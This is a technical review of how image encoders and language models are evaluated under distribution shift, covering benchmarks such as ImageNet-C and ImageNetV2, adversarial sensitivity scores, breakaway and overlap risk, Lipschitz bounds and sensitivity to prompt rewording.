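the probability of a correct answer, averaged over corruptions c. An adversarial perturbation is instead a small change chosen to do the most harm to one particular model. If the attacker can choose a new change δ for each image, adversarial robustness is

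P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ < b ),

where b limits the size of the change. Finding the worst δ takes a search, usually guided by the model's own gradients.

Average and worst-case accuracy can differ greatly. If a model classifies an image correctly under 999 of 1,000 small changes, its average accuracy on that image is 99.9% but its worst-case accuracy is zero. Worst-case accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any random choice among the same changes. The bound doesn't cover changes outside the limit, such as thick fog, which alters pixels far more than the usual values of b allow.

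Hendrycks and Dietterich also built ImageNet-P, which falls between these two. It contains short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame, for instance by sliding one pixel at a time. The score is the probability that the model's prediction changes between neighbouring frames, again divided by AlexNet's. A ResNet-18 changed its prediction 15.6% of the time when the image was gradually rescaled. The score needs no labels because it only compares the model's predictions with each other. A model that always gave the same wrong answer would get a perfect score, so the score is useful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

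Training a model against adversarial perturbations can also make its predictions more stable under perturbations that aren't designed to fool it, even if the training doesn't stop attackers. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence that other researchers had already shown how to defeat. It still reduced prediction changes by 41% on a small version of ImageNet-P.

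## Why does an unknown shift favour a measure tied to no benchmark?

Every benchmark described so far tests a shift that somebody chose in advance, so a developer who doesn't know which shift is coming can't easily say which benchmark matters. An alternative is to measure a property of the encoder itself, such as its sensitivity to small input changes. The argument for doing this has four premises:

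1. When the developer releases the encoder, the coming shift is unknown.
2. Robustness to one kind of shift does not reliably carry over to another.
3. Without target data, nobody can run an estimator that needs target data.
4. The developer can run a source-only diagnostic, which needs none.

So the developer has a reason to use a source-only diagnostic and not to rely on a benchmark of one particular shift.

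Whether robustness carries over has to be tested, and the answer depends on the shifts and models compared. Whether the shift is unknown varies by case. It is usually unknown for a public encoder, but often known for a hospital that wants a model for its own wards. The other two premises are true almost by definition and don't establish much. Many diagnostics a developer could run are useless, so the argument also needs evidence that the chosen one is informative about how the model behaves after the shift.

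Petrov and Kwiatkowska argue that an encoder's evaluation should not depend on a task. Labels belong to a task, so a labelled test judges the encoder only for that task, and the labels may be incomplete or misleading. In their example, an attacker with a public encoder alters a photograph of a cat until its representation resembles a dog's. The altered photograph can fool a private classifier that the attacker has never seen, because the weakness is in the encoder.

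Nern and colleagues point out that their adversarial sensitivity (AS) score can be computed on unlabelled images before anyone specifies a downstream task. The score is the furthest that a small input change can move the model's representation of an image, averaged over a set of images. According to Yu and colleagues, evaluation without target data has to examine the model or its training data.

The preference for source-only measures is one way to combine these researchers' positions rather than an established view, and none of them draws the full conclusion. Petrov and Kwiatkowska study changes too small to alter what an image shows, as do Nern and colleagues, and neither group claims that an encoder with low sensitivity will be accurate at a new hospital. Yu and colleagues insist that any evaluation must make assumptions about the type and degree of shift.

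### Three levels of access to target data

Yu and colleagues' division of evaluation methods by the target data they need shows when the argument applies.

| Target data | What an evaluator can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled | Measure accuracy | Radiologists at the new hospital diagnose a sample of its X-rays |
| Unlabelled | Predict accuracy | A model trained on patients from Beijing and Shanghai is about to be used in Guangzhou, which has supplied images without diagnoses |
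| None | Study the model or its training data | The developer of a self-driving car has only records of past driving |

This argument fails if the new hospital has labelled images. Suppose a model is right on 160 of 200 randomly chosen X-rays from that hospital. Its estimated accuracy there is 80%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. This estimate is likely to be more direct than anything inferred from a property of the encoder.

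Unlabelled images are less informative but still useful. The survey describes a method from Garg and colleagues that uses the model's confidence to predict its error rate on the target. The method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples below it equals the model's error rate on the source. The predicted error rate on the target is the share of target examples below the same threshold. For example, if a model is wrong on 10% of source images and its confidence is below 0.7 on 10% of source images, the threshold is 0.7. If 25% of the Guangzhou images fall below that threshold, the predicted error rate there is 25%.

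Such predictions can fail too. Methods that rely on confidence often struggle with subpopulation shift, because a model that has learned a spurious correlation can be wrong with high confidence. Yu and colleagues add that few papers in this area state which kinds of shift their method can handle, and most implicitly assume covariate shift. Even so, a method that uses the Guangzhou images draws on information unavailable to any source-only diagnostic.

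Nern and colleagues also use unlabelled target data for their own forecasts. An encoder that had been made robust to adversarial changes on ImageNet had an AS score of 1.27 on ImageNet but 15.7 on the downstream CIFAR-10 images, and a linear probe on CIFAR-10 lost most of its accuracy under attack. The CIFAR-10 score indicated this weakness, which a developer with only the ImageNet score would have missed.

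The argument applies fully only when there are no target data. For this case the survey lists four properties that one can study:

- Distributional robustness: how high the model's error can get if the source distribution changes by a limited amount.
- Stability: how far the distribution has to change before the error becomes unacceptable.
- Invariance: whether the relationship that the model has learned stays the same across training environments.
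- Flatness: how little the loss rises when the model's weights change slightly.

This list doesn't include how much a representation moves when the input changes, so the survey supports source-only evaluation in general more than it supports sensitivity measures. But the survey focuses on supervised models, and its formulas for the listed properties mostly use a loss that requires labels. A developer who has pretrained an encoder on unlabelled photographs can't compute such a loss for a diagnosis that nobody has asked for yet, but can still measure the representation, because that doesn't require labels.

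The level of access to target data can also change after a model is released. The encoder's developer has no target data at release, but the hospital has unlabelled X-rays before it switches the model on, and it can pay radiologists to label some. The argument is about what the developer should do, and is no reason for the hospital to skip testing the model on its own patients.

### Does robustness to one kind of shift carry over to another?

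Taori and colleagues tested whether robustness to synthetic shift predicts robustness to natural shift. For models that used a robustness method or extra training data, they compared effective robustness (accuracy under shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts) on synthetic shifts and on ImageNetV2. The correlation was −0.05 for adversarial attacks and 0.24 for image corruptions, so robustness to corruptions accounts for about 6% of the variation in robustness on ImageNetV2.

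Effective robustness varied little on ImageNetV2, where even the models that stood out were only 1 or 2 points above the line, and this probably lowered the correlations. But Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions with their other natural shifts, and several models had high effective robustness on synthetic shifts and almost none on natural ones.

They also looked at each synthetic shift separately, and none consistently predicted robustness to natural shift, though some did better than others. For instance, robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur was more closely related to robustness on newly collected photographs. Yet models trained on brightened or blurred images gained little on those photographs, so the relationship may not be causal. Adversarial robustness correlated most strongly with robustness across neighbouring video frames, and both involve very small changes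 to an image. Robustness may carry over best when the two shifts are alike, as Mintun and colleagues found for data augmentation and corruptions.

Methods designed for synthetic changes also gave only small gains on the unseen subclasses of BREEDS. Santurkar and colleagues found that adversarial training and training on images with erased blocks helped most, but sometimes lowered source accuracy.

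Retraining the last layer on labelled target images improved the results, especially for adversarially trained networks, which came close to their original source accuracy on Living-17. This matters for reusable encoders, because someone who fits a linear probe also trains a new last layer. Training against small input changes seems to have produced features that were useful for unseen subclasses, although the original last layer couldn't use them well. Networks trained on restyled images did consistently worse, so this benefit doesn't extend to every robustness method.

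Wiles and colleagues made the broadest comparison of methods. They trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six image data sets, and tested them under spurious correlation, low-data drift and unseen data shift. No method was always best:

- Under spurious correlation, the best method was to train an image generator to change the nuisance attribute, and then add its images to the training data.
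- Under low-data drift, pretraining on ImageNet was best.
- Under unseen data shift, ImageNet pretraining was among the best methods overall, but other methods beat it on Camelyon17's tissue images and iWildCam's wildlife photographs.

How well each method worked also depended on details of the task. Random colour changes during training were essential on two data sets of simple objects and harmful on Camelyon17. In a toy data set of coloured shapes, the methods performed differently at recognising shapes in unseen colours, but all were perfect at recognising colours on unseen shapes. Wiles and colleagues concluded that a developer can't tell from the data set alone which method will be best.

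This problem also arises in reinforcement learning. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* considers changes in an agent's starting state, its observations, how it carries out its decisions, how its environment works, and its rewards. The ranking of methods depended on which of these changed, so a method that did well under one change was not necessarily robust to another.

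Most of this evidence supports the premise, but it is also a problem for sensitivity measures, because a small adversarial change is itself a synthetic shift. If robustness to synthetic shifts is a poor guide to robustness to natural ones, then low sensitivity to adversarial changes is also weak evidence that a model will work in a new hospital. Taori and colleagues measured the accuracy of classifiers, not the movement of representations, but the correlation of −0.05 they found is still a reason to doubt that the movement of representations will predict robustness to natural shift.

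A defender of sensitivity measures can reply that they serve a more limited purpose. Nern and colleagues prove a bound on how much small input changes can harm a linear classifier built on the encoder, whatever the classifier's task. This bound is useful even if it has no bearing on natural shift. But if it has none, the failure of benchmarks to predict one another is no longer a reason to prefer a sensitivity measure, because the measure would also fail to predict performance under other kinds of shift.

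### In-support and out-of-support shifts

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* suggests why pretraining protects against some shifts and not others. It calls a shift in-support if every target input could plausibly have come from the source, and out-of-support if some could not.

Suppose a model is fine-tuned to tell cats from dogs on source photographs in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. If most cats in the target photographs, which the model sees in deployment, are outdoors, the shift is in-support because the source already had a few outdoor cats. If the source photographs were all taken by day and the target photographs by night, the shift is out-of-support.

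A theorem about logistic regression shows why pretraining might help only with out-of-support shifts. The model scores an input x by w · x, where w is a vector of weights, and the sign of the score determines the predicted class. Assume that the source inputs all lie in a subspace W, which means that they lack some kinds of variation, and that the training loss has a minimum. With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent from initial weights w₀ then ends at

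ŵ = w* + (the part of w₀ orthogonal to W),

where w* depends only on the source data. The reason is that the gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Every training step therefore moves the weights within W and leaves the rest of w₀ as it was.

For example, let the first feature describe an animal's ears and the second the darkness of the photograph, which is always 0 in daytime photographs. If the initial weights are (0.3, −2), training on daytime photographs might change them to (1.5, −2). A daytime photograph's score is then 1.5 times the ear feature, and it would be the same whatever the initial weights were. But a night photograph in which both features equal 1 gets a score of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which is wrong if the correct score is positive. If pretraining had set the second weight to 0, the night photograph's score would have been 1.5.

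Neural networks are more complicated, so the researchers tested the idea on altered versions of ImageNet. They made two in-support shifts, one by giving images a tint that matched the label only in the source, and the other by changing how common each class was. They made two out-of-support shifts, one by tinting only the target images and the other by turning the target images upside down. Fine-tuned pretrained models had substantial effective robustness to the out-of-support shifts and almost none to the in-support ones.

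They found a similar contrast between natural shifts. Of 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet, some had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, but none had more than 1.80 points on ImageNetV2. The largest model had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion captioned images. The researchers then trained a classifier to separate images that looked like ImageNet from images that didn't. On both ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretraining gave more effective robustness on the images classified as unlike ImageNet.

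ImageNetV2 fits the explanation less well, because pretraining helped little even on the images that the classifier had marked as unfamiliar. The researchers suggest that ImageNetV2 is so similar to ImageNet that its images are harder but not really new. That is plausible, but it means that their way of splitting a data set doesn't always identify the images on which pretraining should help.

Yang and colleagues find that better pretraining raises worst-group accuracy, though most of their shifts only change the proportions of known groups. This need not conflict with these results, because a model can become more accurate on its worst group without gaining effective robustness if it also becomes more accurate overall.

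One deployment can involve both kinds of shift. FMoW's satellite images, for example, combine new years with underrepresented regions. Starting from CLIP and refitting the last layer on data balanced between regions each helped, but they mostly corrected different images, and combining them worked best. A developer who tested a model only on new years could therefore miss its weakness on underrepresented regions. Robustness can also fail to carry over between two natural shifts, as the contrast between ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch shows.

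### Accuracy often carries over even when robustness does not

There is also evidence that an unknown shift matters less than the argument assumes. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that accuracy before a shift correlated strongly with accuracy after it. This held for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite and wildlife images, and a synthetic object-pose task. It also held across architectures, training settings and amounts of training data. The correlation was weaker for Camelyon17 and some CIFAR-10-C corruptions.

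These correlations are compatible with what Taori and colleagues found. A generally better model tends to be better on many kinds of data, even if its advantage over equally accurate models on one shift disappears on another. But a developer mainly cares about accuracy. If source accuracy predicted target accuracy under every shift, the developer could choose the model with the best source accuracy without knowing which shift was coming.

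Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) tested this on a wider range of tasks in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They formed 172 pairs of source and target data from 36 data sets and fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks from nine pretrained architectures. When they plotted target accuracy against source accuracy, they saw four patterns.

| Pattern | Example | What it means for choosing a model |
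|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Clip art → sketches | The model with the best source accuracy is a good choice |
| Vertical line | Sketches → photographs | Models with nearly equal source accuracy differ widely on the target |
| Flat line near zero | Infographics → quick drawings | Every model fails on the target |
| No clear trend | One wildlife camera → another | Source accuracy says little about target accuracy |

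So the strong correlation is common but not universal. Wenzel and colleagues never found higher source accuracy systematically accompanied by lower target accuracy, which makes source accuracy a safe criterion even where it is uninformative.

They also compared source accuracy with other measures taken on source data, and source accuracy best predicted target accuracy. They then checked whether each of the other measures was related to the error left in that prediction. Accuracy under adversarial attack added almost nothing, and accuracy on corrupted source images added little. Adversarial accuracy did, however, predict accuracy under synthetic corruptions and under attacks on the target images.

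A developer with a task and labelled source data should therefore start with source accuracy, which is a source-only diagnostic. The encoder's developer can't do this for a task that doesn't exist yet, but can still measure accuracy on ImageNet. Wenzel and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy was among the strongest predictors of target accuracy, even after accounting for accuracy on the downstream source data. This is direct evidence against the argument's conclusion, since a score tied to one benchmark helped predict accuracy under many shifts. The evidence is limited because the networks came from only nine architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet or a larger version of it, and it may not extend to encoders trained on other kinds of image.

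Some training methods help with more than one kind of shift. Wiles and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining and simple data augmentation often improved accuracy under all three of their shifts. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) reports that a method designed for label shift also performed well under subpopulation shift and shifts over time. The method's formal guarantee covers only changes in the proportions of groups whose contents stay the same. It may have worked more widely because other shifts also change how often a model is wrong on each class, which the method is designed to control. These results show that gains under one shift sometimes carry over to others, which is consistent with the premise that carry-over is unreliable.

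### Could a developer test on a benchmark of every kind?

If one benchmark is not enough, a developer could use several, with at least one each for natural, subpopulation and synthetic shift. Wenzel and colleagues' results support this. When they had other shifted data sets for the same task, average accuracy on those was the best predictor of accuracy on a new one, better than source accuracy. A company with labelled X-rays from five hospitals should therefore train on some of the hospitals and test on the rest. It would learn more from this than from any measure of sensitivity tested so far.

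The encoder's developer is in a weaker position because they don't yet know the task. Wenzel and colleagues used additional data sets with the same classes as the target, which no one can choose without knowing the task. Results on sketches of household objects may be a poor guide to results on tissue samples.

One benchmark also cannot represent a whole kind of shift. Pretrained models gained on ImageNet-Sketch and hardly at all on ImageNetV2, though both are natural shifts. A developer who had tested on only one would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that their tests probably miss some shifts, and that fixed data sets may not be enough to establish that a model is safe to deploy. Santurkar and colleagues expect no single benchmark to be comprehensive and recommend that researchers keep adding new ones. Large pretraining collections make this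 harder, because the next collection may include a new test set's images or similar ones.

Wiles and colleagues draw a different lesson from the failure of robustness to carry over. They advise researchers to focus on shifts they know something about, and to evaluate methods in the context where people will use them. This is good advice when researchers can follow it, and complete ignorance of the shift is probably rarer than the argument for a benchmark-free measure implies. The developer of an encoder for chest X-rays can expect new scanners, different rates of disease and different mixes of patients, and can test for all three. But someone developing a general-purpose encoder can't list the likely shifts for every possible user.

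A sensitivity measure needs no labels, so a developer can run it alongside whatever benchmarks seem relevant. The argument gives a good reason to add such a measure when the task and the shift are both unknown, but not to drop the benchmarks. The developer still has to choose which images to use and which input changes to try, and those choices involve assumptions about the coming shift.

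## How is a model's sensitivity measured?

Measuring a model's sensitivity requires choosing which inputs to alter, which alterations to allow (the perturbation set), and how to measure the effect on the model. The same model can look stable or fragile depending on these choices.

### The adversarial sensitivity score

Nern and colleagues define the adversarial sensitivity (AS) score of an encoder g on images x₁, …, xₙ as

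AS = (1/n) Σᵢ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ‖g(xᵢ + δ) − g(xᵢ)‖.

Here δ is a change to an image's pixel values, and ε is the largest size allowed for that change. The formula takes the largest movement for each image and averages these across images.

The size of δ can be measured in several ways, including the L2 norm, which is its Euclidean length, and the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Nern and colleagues used both on 64 × 64 pictures of simple shapes, each with a bound of 16/255 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Under the L∞ bound, an untrained network scored 29.25 and a trained one 23.80. Under the L2 bound the order reversed, with 1.69 for the untrained network and 3.15 for the trained one. The L∞ bound is much looser because it lets all 4,096 pixels change by 16/255 at once, which can make δ 64 times as long as the L2 bound allows.

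The score also depends on the images and how they are prepared. With an L∞ bound of 1/255, an ImageNet encoder scored 2.75 on photographs of places such as forests and streets, but 53.2 on small pictures of clothing. Its CIFAR-10 score of 15.7, mentioned earlier, came from images enlarged from 32 to 256 pixels across. When the researchers enlarged them only to 64, it scored 8.2. An AS score therefore means little unless one knows the norm, the bound and the images.

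### Searching for the largest movement

Nobody can calculate the maximum exactly for a general deep network, so researchers search for it by projected gradient ascent. Attackers use the same method to fool classifiers, but here the aim is to increase the distance between two representations. For an L∞ bound, Petrov and Kwiatkowska use these steps:

1. Add a small random change to every pixel. Without it, the two representations would be identical, and the gradient would give no direction in which to move.
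2. Compute the gradient of the distance between the altered and original representations with respect to the pixels.
3. Change every pixel by a fixed small amount in the direction that increases the distance.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2.

For example, the linear encoder g(x) = Ax with A = diag(3, 0.5) multiplies the first input number by 3 and the second by 0.5. With an L2 bound of 0.1, the worst change is δ = (0.1, 0), which moves every representation by 0.3, while δ = (0, 0.1) moves it by only 0.05. For changes of length 0.1 in random directions, the mean squared movement is 0.1² × (3² + 0.5²) / 2 = 0.04625, so the root-mean-square movement is about 0.215.

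Suppose the search starts at δ = (0.05, 0.05), where the movement is 0.152. The gradient points almost entirely along the first coordinate. If the search takes steps of length 0.1 and shrinks δ back to the bound after each one, the movement rises to 0.283 after one step and 0.296 after two. But a search that started at exactly (0, 0.1) would have no gradient along the first coordinate, so the movement would stay at 0.05.

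The search tries only allowed changes, so the movement it finds can't exceed the true maximum. Its score is therefore a lower bound, and a low score may mean only that the search missed a larger movement. This matters for Nern and colleagues' theorems, which use the true maximum. The team sensibly chose the search settings that gave the highest scores, with 20 steps per image.

Random changes underestimate the maximum even more when the input contains many numbers. If the linear encoder took 10,000 numbers and multiplied one by 3 and the rest by 0.5, the maximum movement would still be 0.3, but the root-mean-square movement under random changes would be only about 0.05.

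A short search can miss much of a model's sensitivity. Petrov and Kwiatkowska measured how far an encoder's representation of an image moved when the image was altered, and compared this with the distances between representations of different images. For PixPro, an encoder trained without labels, the median movement exceeded the distance for 14% of pairs after 5 search steps, 86% after 10 and 99.9% after 50. Each pixel could change by up to 0.05, but the steps were 0.001, so five steps could cover only a tenth of that limit. When they doubled the limit, the five-step figure fell to 11%. The true maximum can't fall when the limit rises, because the higher limit still allows every change the lower one did.

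The gradient can also be uninformative, a problem called gradient masking, which makes an encoder look more stable than it is. As a check, Petrov and Kwiatkowska added random noise to each image and estimated a radius that contains at least half of the resulting representations, with a probabilistic guarantee. This method doesn't use gradients, but it measures the effect of typical noise rather than the effect of the worst change.

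### The scale problem

Multiplying A by 10 makes every distance between representations ten times larger and raises the linear encoder's score from 0.3 to 3. If the weights of the linear head are then divided by 10, the scaling cancels and every prediction stays the same. The classifier is exactly as robust as before, although its encoder's AS score is ten times higher.

AS scores for different encoders are therefore not directly comparable. Nern and colleagues compare one encoder's scores on two sets of images, which avoids the problem because both sets of scores are on the same scale.

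In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) sets out the requirement that a statistic meant to describe a model's function should not change when the hidden coordinates change but the function doesn't. Karasan rotated the hidden coordinates of five language models without affecting their outputs. The rotations reversed a median of 26% of the decisions that depended on one statistic, which is based on a count of a representation's important dimensions. A rotation would not change the AS score, because rotations preserve Euclidean distances, but the score fails the requirement under rescaling.

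### Quantiles, breakaway risk and overlap risk

Petrov and Kwiatkowska remove the dependence on scale by comparing distances with other distances from the same encoder. Let d be the distance between two images' representations, and let x̂ be the version of image x that moves furthest from x. They define:

- Universal quantile: the share of pairs of ordinary images whose distance is no greater than d(x̂, x). This is the percentage given above for PixPro.
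- Breakaway risk: P[d(x̂, x′) < d(x̂, x)], the probability that the altered image is closer to another random image x′ than to its own original.
- Overlap risk: P[d(x, a(x′, x)) < d(x, a(x, x′))], where a(x, x′) is x altered to come as close as possible to x′. This is the probability that, after each image has moved towards the other, the altered x′ is closer to the original x than the altered x is.

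The linear encoder can illustrate both risks. Suppose that x has the representation (0, 0) and x′ has (0.45, 0). An allowed change can move x to 0.3 along the first coordinate. It has then broken away, because it is closer to x′ (0.15) than to its original position (0.3). An allowed change can also move x′ to 0.15, which is closer to the original x than the altered x is at 0.3, so the pair also overlaps. Multiplying the encoder's output by 10 multiplies all these distances by 10 and leaves both comparisons unchanged.

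This works only if every coordinate is rescaled by the same factor. If we multiply only the second coordinate by 10 and divide the matching head weights by 10, the predictions again stay the same. But the second coordinate becomes the more sensitive one, and distances between images change by different factors, so the quantiles and both risks can change.

Breakaway risk also accounts for how crowded the representations are, because a movement that is harmless where images are far apart can cause confusion where they are close together.

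### A benchmark with no clear winner

Petrov and Kwiatkowska measured seven ResNet50 encoders on unlabelled photographs. One was trained with ImageNet labels and the other six without labels. The table gives percentages, with an L∞ bound of 0.05. Lower is better except for accuracy, which comes from a linear probe on ImageNet.

| Encoder | Median quantile, 5 steps | Breakaway risk | Overlap risk | Probe accuracy |
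|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, trained with labels | 98.7 | 0.120 | 92.5 | 74 |
| PixPro | 14.4 | 0.190 | 39.7 | 58 |
| AMDIM | 81.3 | 0.414 | 34.3 | 62 |
| SimCLR v2 | 43.7 | 0.039 | 45.6 | 67 |
| SimSiam | 72.6 | 0.146 | 40.7 | 63 |
| MoCo, non-semantic negatives | 46.8 | 0.211 | 93.5 | 50 |
| MoCo v2 | 65.1 | 0.254 | 91.8 | 67 |

No encoder was best on every measure. AMDIM had the lowest overlap risk but the highest breakaway risk, and SimCLR v2 had the lowest breakaway risk. PixPro's lead on the quantile is probably due to the short search, since all seven encoders reached 99.9% after 50 steps.

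A breakaway risk is the probability that one random image is closer to the altered image than its own original is, so even a risk of 0.254% means about 2,540 closer images in a collection of a million. With each of these encoders, the original was still the nearest image for at most 0.1% of altered images.

They then trained three versions of MoCo v2 for ten more epochs (passes through the training images) on altered images. The changes moved each image towards another image in the first version, moved it as far as possible from its original in the second, and increased MoCo's own training loss in the third. The table again gives percentages.

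| MoCo v2 version | Median quantile, 50 steps | Breakaway risk | Original still nearest | Overlap risk | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9 | 0.254 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 67 |
| Towards another image | 75.4 | 0.049 | 17.0 | 0.0 | 60 |
| Away from the original | 30.4 | 0.001 | 35.6 | 0.0 | 60 |
| Training loss | 3.4 | 0.000 | 64.4 | 0.0 | 57 |

Sensitivity fell on every measure, and accuracy fell by 7 to 10 points. But the overlap risk of zero came from a search of only ten steps. The researchers also tried to fool linear probes with the cat-and-dog attack described earlier. With three steps, the attack succeeded 34% of the time with the original encoder and 15% to 19% of the time with the new versions. With 50 steps, it succeeded 76% of the time with the original and 72% to 76% with the new versions, although people could more easily notice the changes needed to fool the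 new versions.

The same training worked less well on MoCo v3, a later version with a transformer architecture. Overlap risk fell from 62.8% to between 4.4% and 9.6%, but breakaway risk rose from 0.230% to between 0.285% and 0.406%. Petrov and Kwiatkowska suggest that the learning rate may have been too low. A developer who measured only one of the two risks would have misjudged the training's effect.

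### Lipschitz constants and the modulus of continuity

The AS score measures movement around particular images, within one bound. A Lipschitz constant covers every pair of inputs. It is the smallest number L for which

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

always holds. For the linear encoder, L = 3. If both use the same norms, the AS score can't exceed L × ε, so knowing L would give a guarantee instead of a search result.

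*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) notes that a tight global value of L is hard to compute for deep networks, and that much work has gone into bounds and approximations. The simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' constants, but it can be too high because one layer may shrink what the previous layer stretched. If a second layer, diag(0.5, 3), follows A, the bound is 3 × 3 = 9, although the two layers together only multiply each input by 1.5.

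*Beyond Lipschitz* (Dölz, Multerer and Palma, 2026) compared estimates of the Lipschitz constant for a three-layer network that predicts Californian house prices. The product bound was 134. The ratio of output change to input change between actual data points reached 5.22, so the true constant is at least that high. ECLipsE, a more refined method, gave 4.10, which is therefore too low.

They recommend the modulus of continuity, which shows how sensitivity varies with the size of the change:

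ω(t) = the largest ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ over all inputs at most t apart.

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is steep only near zero. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, which alone would allow two inputs 100 apart to have outputs 100 apart. Its modulus of continuity never exceeds 2, because all its outputs lie between −1 and 1.

The discrete modulus takes the maximum only over pairs of points in a data set. Computing it requires the model's inputs and outputs but not its weights, and the result is a lower bound on the true modulus. For any t below the smallest distance between two images in the data set, the discrete modulus is zero for every model. Two different photographs are rarely as similar as a photograph and a slightly altered copy, so a developer interested in tiny changes would have to add altered copies. Dölz and colleagues prove that the discrete modulus approaches the true one as the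 data fill the input space, but no collection of photographs comes close to filling it.

A very low modulus can be a sign that a network has failed to learn. In the same study, 20-layer networks learned almost nothing about house prices, and their estimated Lipschitz constants were around 10⁻⁷ because their output hardly varied. Dölz and colleagues therefore compare a network's modulus with that of the correct answers, which requires labels. They tested the outputs of trained networks and have not yet applied the measure to the internal representations of transformers.

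### Rewording a prompt

Adding 0.001 to a word makes no sense, so researchers who study language models often reword the prompt without changing its meaning. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, define sensitivity at a prompt x as

S(x) = average over rewordings x′ of D(p(·|x), p(·|x′)),

where p(·|x) gives the probability of each answer and D measures the difference between two distributions. One option for D is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

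Suppose a model answers "yes" to a prompt with probability 0.9 and "no" otherwise. Four rewordings of the prompt give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4. Their total variation distances from the original answer distribution are 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.5. The average is 0.15, but the worst case is 0.5.

Hiremath and Hiremath prefer the average because they can estimate it by sampling and because it describes typical use. They also substitute it for the maximum in a bound on worst-case error. This isn't valid, because the average can be much smaller than the maximum. The worst wording also matters in practice. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes a benchmark on which even high-performing models did substantially worse with their worst wording, which was often unpredictable.

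This measure avoids the scale problem because it compares probabilities, which don't change if hidden representations are rescaled and the next layer compensates. It can't be used on an encoder without a classifier because there are no such probabilities to compare.

Rewordings have no natural unit of size. *Compared to What?* (2026) found that a model's answers to original and paraphrased prompts agreed less when the paraphrase changed a larger share of the tokens (words or pieces of words). So two sensitivity scores are comparable only if the rewordings change the prompts by similar amounts. By default, Hiremath and Hiremath use 50% paraphrases, 30% small edits such as synonyms, and 20% rewordings chosen to change the model's answer. They also have to check that each paraphrase has the same correct answer as the original prompt.

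*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) samples paraphrases of a prompt to estimate how much of a model's uncertainty comes from the wording. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) uses gradients to derive an upper bound on how far the log probabilities of the next token can differ between two prompts with the same meaning. The bound correlates strongly with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of how much responses vary between such prompts, but it is too high to show that a model is insensitive to wording.

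### Inputs and costs

| Measure | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| AS score | Encoder with gradients, unlabelled images | 20 search steps per image, each with a forward and a backward pass |
| Universal quantile | The same, plus distances between ordinary images | The search, plus about 50 million distances for a reference set of 10,000 images |
| Breakaway risk | Encoder with gradients, unlabelled images | 25 search steps per image, then comparisons with other images |
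| Overlap risk | Encoder with gradients, pairs of unlabelled images | Two searches of 10 steps per pair |
| Product of layer constants | The model's weights | One constant per layer, with no data |
| Discrete modulus | Inputs and the model's outputs | One run per input, then a comparison of every pair |
| Sensitivity to rewording | Prompts, rewordings and answer probabilities | Five runs per prompt with four rewordings, plus the work of producing them |

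The step counts are those that the researchers used, and a longer search would cost proportionally more.

Computing the discrete modulus by comparing every pair of inputs requires too much computation on large data sets. Dölz and colleagues instead split the data into batches and compare inputs only within each batch. On a laptop, this took 120 minutes for about 1.5 million ImageNet images with batches of 10, and 442 minutes with batches of 1,000. Batching can miss the most extreme pairs. For a network trained on MNIST digits, the estimated Lipschitz constant was 0.179 with batches of 10 and 0.242 with all pairs.

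A few rewordings of each input may be enough to measure a language model's sensitivity. Hiremath and Hiremath combined sensitivity with the model's own uncertainty to predict its errors on a question-answering task. The AUROC was 0.735 with one rewording, 0.741 with four and 0.742 with eight. This suggests that four rewordings are enough to predict errors, though they may not include the wording on which the model performs worst.

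Limited access to the model also restricts the choice of measure. A hospital that can only send images to an encoder over the internet can't compute gradients, so it can't run the standard search for an AS score. It can still try random changes or compute a discrete modulus, but both are more likely to miss the most damaging change.

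## What does low sensitivity guarantee on a downstream task?

A sensitivity score describes an encoder, but users care about the classifier they build on it. Nern and colleagues connect the two with two theorems about linear probes. One bounds how much a small input change can raise a classifier's loss, and the other gives a condition under which such a change can't alter the prediction. Both hold for any downstream classification task and any way of pretraining the encoder. In the experiments, the loss bound was too loose to be useful as a guarantee, but the AS score did signal the worst failures.

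### From movement to loss

The classifier is f(x) = W g(x), where g is the frozen encoder and W is the linear head. Its loss ℓ measures how far the scores f(x) are from favouring the correct label y. The clean loss is the average of ℓ over a set of images. The adversarial loss is the average after an attacker has changed each image, within the bound ε, so as to raise ℓ as much as possible. Four steps limit the difference between them:

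1. For an image x, let δ be the allowed change that raises the loss most.
2. Assume that the loss is Lipschitz, so that if no class score changes by more than t, the loss changes by at most C × t.
3. The score of class i is the product of row W_i and the representation. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it changes by at most ‖W_i‖ × ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖. No score can therefore change by more than L(W), the length of the longest row, times the movement of the representation.
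4. The change that raises the loss most can't move the representation further than the change that moves it furthest. The average of these largest movements is the AS score.

Together, these steps give

adversarial loss − clean loss ≤ C × L(W) × AS.

For cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, C is 2. The loss equals log Σ_j exp(f_j) − f_y, and if every score changes by at most t, each of the two terms changes by at most t, so the loss changes by at most 2t.

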